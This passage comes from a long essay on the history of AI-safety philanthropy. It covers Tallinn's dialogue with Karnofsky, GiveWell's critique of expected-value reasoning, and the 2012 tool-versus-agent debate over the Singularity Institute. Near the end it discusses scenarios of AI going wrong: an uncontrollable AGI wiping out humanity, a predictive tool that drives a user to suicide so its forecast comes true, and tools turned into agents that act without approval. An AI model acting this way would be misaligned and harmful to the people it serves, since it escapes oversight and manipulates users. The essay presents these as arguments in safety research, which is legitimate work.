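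Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and agreed that research on friendly AI would probably not help much once that scenario had come about. He still thought the research could make the scenario less likely, by improving the chances that someone built a friendly AI first. Karnofsky conceded that his imagined system would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, would probably be easy to turn into an agent, and might be able to improve itself.

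Near the end, Tallinn tried to reduce the dispute to one probability. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99 percent sure that, barring some other disaster, the first general AI would only give advice, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 percent because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1 percent once he weighed other evidence. If each of three claims has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 73 percent. To reach 99 percent overall, each would need a chance of about 99.7 percent.

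Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought narrow AI would most likely make the institute's work irrelevant before general AI existed. He also saw a very strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in 50 years. He pointed out that anyone can restate a prediction as a long chain of conditions, and he thought the institute's usefulness depended on such a chain. General AI would have to arrive suddenly, in a form the institute's theories covered, and before anyone with better tools had redone its work.

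The objection about long chains is fair, and it applies to both of them. Multiplying conditions gives a sensible answer only if the conditions are the right ones. Karnofsky doubted the last number in Salamon's estimate, her 30 percent for current work, but he did not offer a replacement. He thought that putting a number on something he had very little sense of could make his meaning less clear.

Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the source of their disagreement. Karnofsky attributed it more to philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and to intuitions about how people would use AI than to computer science. Tallinn saw little value in analyzing it further, because he thought their different probabilities for the Google Maps scenario were enough to explain why they valued the institute differently. He accepted that the institute's work would look nearly worthless to someone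 with the beliefs he had attributed to Karnofsky.

After six weeks of talking with Tallinn, a well-informed donor, Karnofsky was no closer to recommending the institute. He told Tallinn that he saw value in discussions like theirs in general, but that the institute was working on a particularly unhelpful part of the subject.

### The two new institutes

Tallinn had told Karnofsky that tools for making AI safe were clearly more valuable than awareness of the problem, but some of his next gifts went to making the problem respectable. In 2012 he founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave nearly $200,000 to start it. By 2018 its roughly 20 researchers were also studying climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that these were "really just gateway drugs", meaning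 that people might come for a familiar threat and stay for AI.

By Tallinn's account, Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times, but began taking them seriously because he met someone with a practical reputation in software who believed them. Tallinn therefore began lending his own reputation to arguments he thought were true but that people would otherwise dismiss. Price's case suggests that even a philosopher may need more than an argument to be persuaded, and the same could easily be true of donors.

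In 2014 Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which in 2015 ran the research program that Musk paid for. By 2018 he had also given more than $310,000 to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which he called "the most interesting place in the universe".

### Investing in the companies

Tallinn also bought shares in companies that were trying to build general AI. His biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists him as a former DeepMind investor and director. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traced Tallinn's fear of AI to that investment. This is unlikely, because he had written to Yudkowsky before DeepMind started in 2010.

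His remarks to Karnofsky suggest why someone worried about AI might invest in an AI company. He expected important advances to come from neuroscientists and AI startups. He knew of between two and five research groups that took safety seriously, and wanted many more, "be they commercial or not". If a startup was going to build the first general AI, it mattered whether its developers understood the danger, and an investor or director could talk to them regularly. People who defend such investments often argue that a promising company will raise money anyway, so a cautious shareholder gains influence without speeding up AI development much.

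The objection is that early money does speed up AI development. A young company may not find another investor on the same terms, and the backing of someone known for worrying about AI can make it look safer to recruits and later investors. Each new company also adds to the competition. Tallinn himself wrote in 2011 that rival groups with powerful AI would face "enormous strategic pressure" to make their own system the strongest. The investment reduces risk overall only if his influence removes more danger than his money adds, and both are very hard to estimate.

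In 2018 Tallinn said that he gave almost entirely to nonprofits, because an organization that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. But in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei approached him while looking for investors in Anthropic. Tallinn became one of its first backers, and the stake made him a billionaire.

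Tallinn is no less worried now. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI did not stay under human control. He wanted a moratorium on training new models, including those of companies he had helped fund, but would let people keep using existing ones.

### Tallinn's later giving

In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million in grants for 2024, about ten thousand times his first check of $5,000. That year he completed a five-year pledge tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. His minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times the lowest price of one ether that year, or $42 million, and did not depend on the estimated risk from AI.

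His view of that risk did affect the timing. In 2018 he said, half joking, that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money became meaningless. In 2025 he said that he had no plan for giving away the rest, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". He also acknowledged that history had shaped his choices. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco or in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there.

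Much of the money now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes panels to recommend grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that Tallinn and the panel members put numbers on how much good additional money would do at each organization (its marginal utility). In 2011 Tallinn had offered Karnofsky no such number for the Singularity Institute. The numbers are still people's judgments, but they let a donor compare organizations. The 2025 round allocated about $34 million, including about $29 million for AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). In total, the fund has helped Tallinn direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

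## GiveWell's objection to taking expected values literally, 2010 to 2014

In the summer of 2010, the year before his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky announced in *Singularity Summit*, a short post on GiveWell's blog, that he would attend the conference. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

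A reader named Paul Crowley asked whether, for people who care about total well-being, any charity that helps people alive today could match one that reduces existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed that it was hard to see how, but he saw "an enormous gulf" between agreeing with that and advising people to support existential risk charities. He had discussed many such projects, and none had convinced him that it would improve humanity's chances by more than everyday good works do. He would have valued a project that actually cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent. It also bothered him that the arguments for such projects would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it.

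Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for GiveWell, replied that a low chance of success does not make a gift foolish. He compared existential risk to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and few people would call it irrational to spend a few minutes voting in an important one. Beckstead then imagined a donor with the same odds of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point:

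*1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000*

With about seven billion people alive, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a billion saves seven lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve this.

Saving seven lives would be an excellent result for a few minutes' effort but a poor one for a lifetime of giving, since $7,000 would have saved as many at GiveWell's 2009 estimate for VillageReach. Beckstead wanted only to show that such a gift was not a swindle, and he accepted that other uses of the money might do more good. To do more good per dollar than VillageReach, the gift would have to remove much more of the risk, or the donor would have to count future people. Salamon estimated that one dollar would save eight lives, about as many as Beckstead hoped for from a lifetime of donations.

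Karnofsky answered that he objected to investing when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. Low probabilities alone did not trouble him. If he had high confidence in the numbers, he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death in expectation. Beckstead replied that people who cannot name a probability can often name a minimum. For example, he did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at no less than one in a thousand. He thought people could set similar minimums for many extinction risks, and he pointed out that ignoring those risks was also a choice.

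Karnofsky would not name a minimum for the institute's chance of success, but he accepted that someone confident it was above 0.01 percent should reach a different conclusion. If success means preventing extinction, a 0.01 percent chance of success has an expected value of 700,000 lives, counting only people already alive. Beckstead's approach works better for estimating the size of the danger than for estimating how much of it one small institute might remove.

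### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky thought that giving to these projects would be a mistake for the same reason as giving in to Pascal's mugging. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill a vast number of simulated people if refused. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but an expected-value calculation multiplies the tiny chance that it is true by the number of victims, so the stranger can make paying look worthwhile by naming a large enough number.

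The probability that the mugger's threat is real should fall as the threat grows, but Yudkowsky showed that under one standard method of setting probabilities, it does not fall fast enough to offset the larger threat. The method is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It measures the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis and halves the starting probability for every extra bit (binary digit). Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. But a short program can produce an enormous number. In Yudkowsky's notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels. The mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people, a number so large that the penalty for complexity hardly changes the result.

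Yudkowsky thought the original argument, Pascal's wager, was easier to answer. In the wager, the reward for believing in God is infinite, but one can imagine another god who rewards only atheists, and the two infinities cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue from 2009, Pascal hands over his wallet to a mugger who deliberately promises only a finite reward.

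Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars, but he worried that an AI might follow a calculation that a person would dismiss. He had published the mugging as an unsolved problem in designing AI three years before Karnofsky used it to explain why he would not fund such projects.

### The explicit expected-value approach

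Karnofsky generalized his objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued against what he called the explicit expected-value approach, which ranks options by a rough calculated expected value without discounting for how unreliable the estimate is. People who use it may admit that their estimate is very rough, but they take it at face value because, they say, it is as likely to be too low as too high.

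One of Karnofsky's examples came from global health. Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, now known as William MacAskill, had argued for recommending the charity Deworm the World without first looking into its advocacy. The charity spent about 74 percent of its money on deworming programs. Crouch reasoned that even if it wasted the rest, the cost of a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. Karnofsky thought the $3.40 estimate might be badly wrong. He had also met numerous people who believed that charities working against extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

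Karnofsky thought that taking expected values literally failed a common-sense test. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Going by the estimates alone, they should let the child drown and fund the research. The approach also rewards charities for secrecy, since any details they publish might lower the estimate. And it ranks a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

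The beer review site BeerAdvocate had a way of dealing with the last problem. It added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. With the same formula, the two restaurants score:

- three reviews: *(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97*
- 200 reviews: *(200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70*

The imaginary reviews act as the prior, meaning what one expected before seeing the evidence. They count for less as real reviews accumulate.

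### The Bayesian adjustment

Charities do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another measure of reliability. He asked Amodei to work out the mathematics for a case in which both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation (SD) measures how wide each curve is, and about two thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the middle. The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, in which each has a weight of one over the square of its standard deviation:

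*adjusted value = (prior mean / prior SD² + estimate / error SD²) ÷ (1 / prior SD² + 1 / error SD²)*

Karnofsky gave the prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One unit of value is then the ordinary spread in how much good a person's actions do. The first term disappears, and the rest simplifies to:

*adjusted value = estimate / (error SD² + 1)*

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 8 if its error is 0.5, to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10.

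For Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky supposed that someone claims a value of X, but so roughly that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. The standard deviation of the error is then also X, and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1):

- for X = 1, it is 1/2, or 0.5
- for X = 10, it is 10/101, or about 0.099
- for X = 1,000, it is 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001

Once X is above 1, a larger claim is worth less. Karnofsky liked this result because he thought a threat to harm one person deserved more weight than an equally unsupported threat to harm a hundred.

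Karnofsky also used his formula against a common defense of long shots, that even a 0.01 percent chance of an estimate being right is enough to justify them. Discounting a claim of 1,000,000 units by that probability leaves 100 units, while his formula leaves about one millionth of a unit. If his assumptions are right, the defense overstates the value by a factor of 100 million.

Several readers, including Ord, replied that this was an argument about how to calculate expected value, and that people should still maximize it. Ord said that Giving What We Can already adjusted informally for weak evidence. He gave the example of someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, whom we should expect to score lower on the next. Amodei agreed that maximizing expected value might be the right goal in theory, but thought that writing down probabilities and payoffs was often a bad way to pursue it. He compared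 this method to explaining World War II by simulating every elementary particle on Earth.

Amodei had meant the formula to show that rough estimates mislead, and did not expect anyone to use it to calculate precise values for real charities. He also doubted that he would ever face a meaningful choice between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

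Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics, and said he would probably still object to the explicit approach if the mathematics turned out to be flawed. He had also declined to endorse the institute a year before he published the formula. The formula is therefore better evidence of how he justified his caution than of what caused it.

### Testing the result

Larger claims lose value in this model partly because Karnofsky let the error grow as fast as the claim. If the error's standard deviation stays at 1, the adjusted value is X/2, so a claim of 1,000 is adjusted to 500. If the error grows only with the square root of the claim, the adjusted value is X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1 as the claim grows.

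Assuming an error as large as the estimate is reasonable for a mugger's claim, but it gives odd results elsewhere. Suppose one project might protect a town, and another has the same uncertain chance of protecting a city with ten times as many people. If the town project has an estimated value of 10 with an error of 10, the city project has an estimated value of 100 with an error of 100. The formula gives the town project a value of about 0.1 and the city project a value of about 0.01. The city project gets the lower value only because more people live in the city, even though the evidence for the two projects is equally good.

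The result also depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, which give extreme values almost no probability. The chance of a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 30,000, and for seven it is less than 1 in 700 billion. Carl Shulman, who wrote about existential risk, objected that Karnofsky's prior made successes that had already happened look nearly impossible. His example was vaccination in poor countries, which appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving charity in rich ones.

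Shulman also gave what he called a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some work to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely cost-effective. The prior implies that no charity can be that cost-effective, and therefore that humanity is doomed, but nobody should be able to conclude this from an assumption about charities.

Karnofsky thought his argument would also work with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This suits charities better because they differ by multiples. Suppose the median value for an ordinary gift is 1, and the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The prior and the estimate then get equal weight, so the adjusted median's logarithm is halfway between the prior's 0 and the estimate's. For a claim of 1,000,000, the logarithm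 is about 13.8, and half of that is 6.9, which gives an adjusted median of 1,000. The mean is about 28 percent higher because the distribution has a long upper tail.

The table compares the versions. The units differ, so only the direction within each column matters.

| Claim | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Normal prior, error fixed at 1 | Log-normal median | Log-normal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
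| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 32 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1,284 |

In the log-normal version, the adjustment removes most of a large claim, but the adjusted value keeps rising with the claim, so someone can still make an option rank first by claiming a large enough value for it.

Karnofsky was partly right, though. If the error in the logarithm also grows with the claim, so that an estimate of 1,000,000 could easily be a million times too high or too low, the adjusted median drops to about 1.07. The result depends on both the choice of distribution and how wrong the estimate might be, which the formula doesn't provide and a donor has to judge.

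The adjustment to Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar depends heavily on that judgment. If an ordinary gift saves a life for $1,000, a generous assumption, her estimate is 8,000 times better. Suppose the prior again has a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. If her estimate has the same spread, the adjusted median is about 89 times better than the ordinary gift, or roughly $11 per life. If her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 20, the advantage falls to about two and a half times, or roughly $400 per life. An error of that size would not be surprising, because her four inputs were guesses.

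### The case against extreme priors

The most detailed reply was *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 LessWrong post funded by MIRI. It argued that the adjustment would make existential risk charities a bad choice only if donors were already almost certain that such high returns did not exist.

The post used a simple bet in which an estimate is either right or worthless. By Salamon's figures, work on AI risk saves a life for about 10 cents, against about $1,000 for international aid. A donor who counts only living people should then prefer aid only if the estimate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. This threshold is helpful, but using it requires the probability that Karnofsky said he could not supply.

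The author also warned against counting the same doubts twice. Salamon may already have considered everything that could go wrong when she chose 30 percent for the chance that current work saves humanity. If so, lowering her final estimate again would be a mistake. GiveWell later had a similar concern about its own models. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, its staff preferred to make skeptical adjustments to the inputs, because a further penalty on the result would take it below what they believed.

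There was better evidence for the risk from asteroids. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every hundred million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. Programs costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent one. By the post's rough arithmetic, they saved a life for about $10,000, ten times the cost through international aid, and also preserved a tiny share of humanity's whole future. Even with a well-grounded probability, asteroid work was a better use of money than aid only for donors who gave the future a lot of weight.

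Karnofsky had suggested testing priors by whether the probability of a huge impact falls faster than the impact rises. The post used a prior that passes this test. Under it, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind is a hundred times as good but a thousand times as rare, so the evidence for it has to be ten times as strong to make up the difference. That is demanding, but a donor might well find such evidence, because most of the million charities are not trying to save as many lives as possible and a donor can rule them out quickly.

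Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had always agreed with the title. He thought the adjustment ruled out only charities that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument for their effectiveness. His prior concerned how good an action was relative to others. People who help someone today might also have a small chance of affecting the far future, so the gap between an ordinary charity and an existential risk charity might be much smaller than it looked.

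The post had estimated one such effect. If a poor country of 100 million people brings the settlement of space forward by a month, then saving one life there brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds, which is trivial compared with even a very small cut in extinction risk. But the estimate covers only speed, and Karnofsky could reply that saving lives might also make the world more stable and therefore safer. The author seems right that it would be a major coincidence if health aid turned out to be the best way to make humanity safer.

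### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people had started using it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not its chance of success was low. He thought people living before superintelligent AI arrived should expect to find plenty of reasonably likely ways to affect the future, so they had no need to bet on tiny probabilities.

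He also considered a solution based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of others, so the starting probability that you are one of them should fall in proportion as that number grows. If a mugger promises to save ten times as many lives, his promise becomes ten times less believable, and the expected value stays the same.

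Yudkowsky called this a "leverage penalty" and worried that it could make people impossible to convince. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Even after the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the listener refuses to believe him, because no evidence that fits into a human brain could overcome a starting probability of one in a googolplex. The listener later rejects a colleague's well-supported theory of physics because it would allow humanity to have a googolplex of descendants.

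The numbers in ordinary arguments about existential risk are far smaller. Yudkowsky assumed the future would hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and put the starting probability of being among the early humans who decide its fate at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming such a low probability takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he thought people get more than enough by seeing that they live on Earth before that future has happened.

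This is a good answer to anyone who says that no human could affect so many lives. It doesn't help a donor much in choosing a charity, because everyone alive today, including people with useless plans, has the same evidence of living early. Yudkowsky thought it was probably a bad idea to apply these lessons to actual charities, and he called his solution weak and recent. Beckstead's dissertation, also from 2013, treated the theory of such long shots much more thoroughly.

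### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

By 2014 Karnofsky was relying less on the formula. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he acknowledged that some people had found his earlier framework convincing, others thought it was flawed, and many had not engaged with it because it was so abstract. He now contrasted two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and combines their conclusions, giving less weight to the less reliable perspectives.

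Karnofsky imagined a charity that vaccinates children and another that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker calculates lives saved per dollar for both. She cuts the vaccination estimate by 50 percent for weak evidence and another 50 percent for doubts about the organization, which leaves a quarter of it. She cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent for other doubts, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. Space research still has the higher estimate if it started more than 2,000 times higher, and with Bostrom's numbers for the future it easily could have.

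A cluster thinker given the same facts counts the calculation in favor of space research, but only a little, because it is so uncertain. The vaccination charity has a good estimate of its own, a better organization, more support from experts and a better record among similar charities. The cluster thinker therefore chooses the vaccination charity, whether space research looked 2,000 times better or 200 billion times better.

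Karnofsky called this limit on uncertain arguments "sandboxing". An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. He admitted that this can look strange, because someone might give as much weight to one charity seeming better run as to the other's goal being 200 billion times as important.

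Karnofsky's main defense was that one bad number can ruin a long calculation. Hanson had listed ten conditions that must hold for having one's body frozen after death to be worthwhile, each with a probability of 50 to 80 percent. The chance that all ten hold is then between about 0.1 and 11 percent. If the true probability of one condition is 1 in 100,000, that chance is at most about 1 in 750,000. Karnofsky also thought that successful forecasters usually combine several models and are suspicious of one whose result is wildly different from the rest. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value should not simply apply a discount for being drunk, since they would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment.

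Cluster thinking has a serious drawback. If a cause really is 100,000 times as important as another, a donor who treats it as ten times as important will give it far too little. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much weight each perspective gets. Karnofsky acknowledged that he found it hard to explain which perspectives he was using and why he trusted some more than others. Salamon's estimate may have been badly wrong, but her readers could change her inputs and see how the result changed.

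Karnofsky valued sequence thinking for finding unusual ideas and making assumptions clear, and he thought the world as a whole needed more of it. He told people who wanted to change his mind that an argument with no apparent flaw was not enough, and that they needed to make it more reliable, for instance by reaching the same conclusion in a different way. Under the 2011 formula, agreement between independent estimates similarly raises the adjusted value. One estimate of 10 with an error of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1. If a hundred independent estimates, each with that error, agree on 10, their combined error is 1 and the adjusted value rises to 5.

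He also gave examples of arguments he had underrated because he had not realized how much work people had put into them. One was the argument, made by effective altruists concerned with the long-term future, about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He had first seen it as a naive chain of logic but now considered it extremely important. By then GiveWell Labs was seriously considering catastrophic risks alongside animal suffering, global health and US intellectual property law, and Karnofsky expected to recommend gifts in several of these areas without ever settling how much the far future matters.

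## GiveWell's 2012 refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute

GiveWell used to tell people who asked about the Singularity Institute that it only looked at certain fields, such as international aid. That reason no longer applied after September 2011, when GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, which could consider a charity of any kind. In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. GiveWell endorsed the decision, but Karnofsky asked readers to attribute the arguments to him alone.

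GiveWell had never recommended the institute, so the refusal took no existing money away. In February 2011 the institute's staff had told GiveWell that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky had wondered then whether to tell current donors to treat the institute as a "hold", meaning that they should continue giving but nobody else should start, or as a "sell". By 2012 he was close to "sell", but he wrote that he would probably try to raise money for the institute if the replies changed his mind.

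Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna read a draft. So did Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011. He generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favor.

### The case for Friendly AI

Karnofsky wrote out the institute's argument as he understood it:

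1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score.
3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. If its utility function is in harmony with what humans want, it will make the world better. Otherwise it will essentially wipe out humanity, or do something worse.
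5. Without great care the function will be the wrong one, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible.
6. Researchers therefore need a theory of how to make AI Friendly before anyone builds the first AGI.

Karnofsky mentioned doubts about how soon AGI would come, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack people instead of bargaining with them. He pointed out that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. If these had been his only doubts, he would still have found the institute's case strong enough to invest in. His main objections were to the institute's plan for dealing with the danger.

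Karnofsky first asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI with a formal argument that it was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disaster above 90 percent. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who had compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers often prove that a system is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or used a bad definition of security. Karnofsky added that the AI might also have a faulty picture of the world, and that the fault might not show until the AI had already changed a great deal. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

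Yudkowsky asked where the 90 percent came from. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012), he argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if he had two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for a wrong guess. He also said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. The proof would show that an AI's goals stayed the same as it rewrote itself, but most of the safety would come from choosing the right goals. One commenter was still worried because hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by combining 14 separate bugs.

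Yudkowsky's question was fair, because Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. But Salamon's 40 percent chance that people would manage to create safeguards was also a guess. Yudkowsky would have worried less if people had plenty of time and could make mistakes without consequences, but Karnofsky thought both conditions would be missing.

Muehlhauser agreed that building Friendly AI was extremely hard, but replied that not trying was worse. A plan that fails 90 percent of the time is a large improvement if every other path ends in disaster 98 percent of the time, but steering people towards it makes disaster more likely if some other path fails only half the time. Muehlhauser concluded that the first objection failed unless Karnofsky could point to something safer. Karnofsky thought there might be safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet, and he also proposed one.

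### Tools and agents

His alternative was the Google Maps idea he had described to Tallinn the year before. In the 2012 version, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely effects, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in almost all modern software. IBM's Watson answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

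The institute had written about "oracles", AIs with goals that people confine and question. Karnofsky's tool would have no goals, and so no reason to trick anyone. People could examine its proposals before acting on them. They could also use it to study how to build a safe agent, and it might help so much that they wouldn't need the institute's earlier theory. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on such tools and seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent.

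Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI, so the world would need security measures against such people instead. This is a good answer for the truly reckless, but it is weaker for developers who are in a hurry and would still use a safety method if it were ready and easy to adopt.

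Yudkowsky thought that a system that "just makes suggestions" sounded safe only because nobody had tried to write it as mathematics. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system, designed to make accurate predictions, reports that the user will certainly die soon. The user despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

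He also doubted that people could check the suggestions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and humans would have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds. A tool also could not score every possible action, because there are too many. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. Yudkowsky inferred that a system able to plan better than humanity would have to do original research and write its own code, and would therefore be much less like a map.

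Karnofsky asked to discuss a precise case and chose AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy themselves. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, by adding up the predictions of an enormous number of programs, and that nobody can tell how those programs represent the world outside. Hutter's equation could not express a goal about that world, and Yudkowsky called fixing this an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because Karnofsky's proposal only works if people can read the system's reasoning.

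Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to blame the institute for neglecting tools. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen them as the obvious solution, and many other people each favored a different one. Much ordinary software acts without waiting for approval. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could read them. He added that deciding to build a tool would itself require experts in Friendly AI, who could work out whether having a human review its plans made them safer.

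A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described how tools become agents in everyday work. Once a program answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible. Tallinn had given Karnofsky a similar warning in 2011. Karnofsky recognized the problem himself in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, might make agents easier and faster to build than tools. The newer methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers.

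Capable AI arrived largely as a tool, much as Karnofsky had expected. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, but people had strong reasons to turn them into agents, and developers did so by connecting the same models to programs that carry out the models' instructions. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length of the tasks such agents could finish had been doubling about every seven months.

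### A chain of uncertain steps

Karnofsky's last major objection, which he had already raised with Tallinn, was that the institute's work would matter only if a long series of things happened, including a sudden jump to AGI. He still expected specialized programs to make its theory obsolete first. Even after a sudden jump, he wrote, Friendliness might not be a separate problem. Programmers judged how intelligent Apple's assistant Siri was by how helpful it was, so a successful AGI project might build in good behavior along the way. He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

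Muehlhauser replied that the case needed fewer assumptions than this. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that some research now could improve the odds. None of this required an AI that suddenly redesigned itself. The change could still be fast, because the hardware might be ready long before the software. Whoever wrote the right program could go from one AI to ten billion as quickly as computers can copy files. Muehlhauser also said that the institute's researchers would not commit themselves to one theory, since part of their job was to judge which work was likely to stay relevant.

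Karnofsky accepted that his objection had less force against an institute with such a broad mission, but he thought a broad mission called for a more impressive team. Donors can check whether a group has made progress on one defined problem, whereas a group that promises to do whatever reduces the risk asks them to trust its judgment. He also noted that Muehlhauser's case for AI as the most important risk covered how much good a solution would do, but not how likely a donor was to help bring one about.

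A 90 percent chance of irrelevance would not have justified the refusal by itself. It would cut Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar to 0.8, or $1.25 per life, still hundreds of times less than GiveWell's estimate for VillageReach.

### When a gift can do harm

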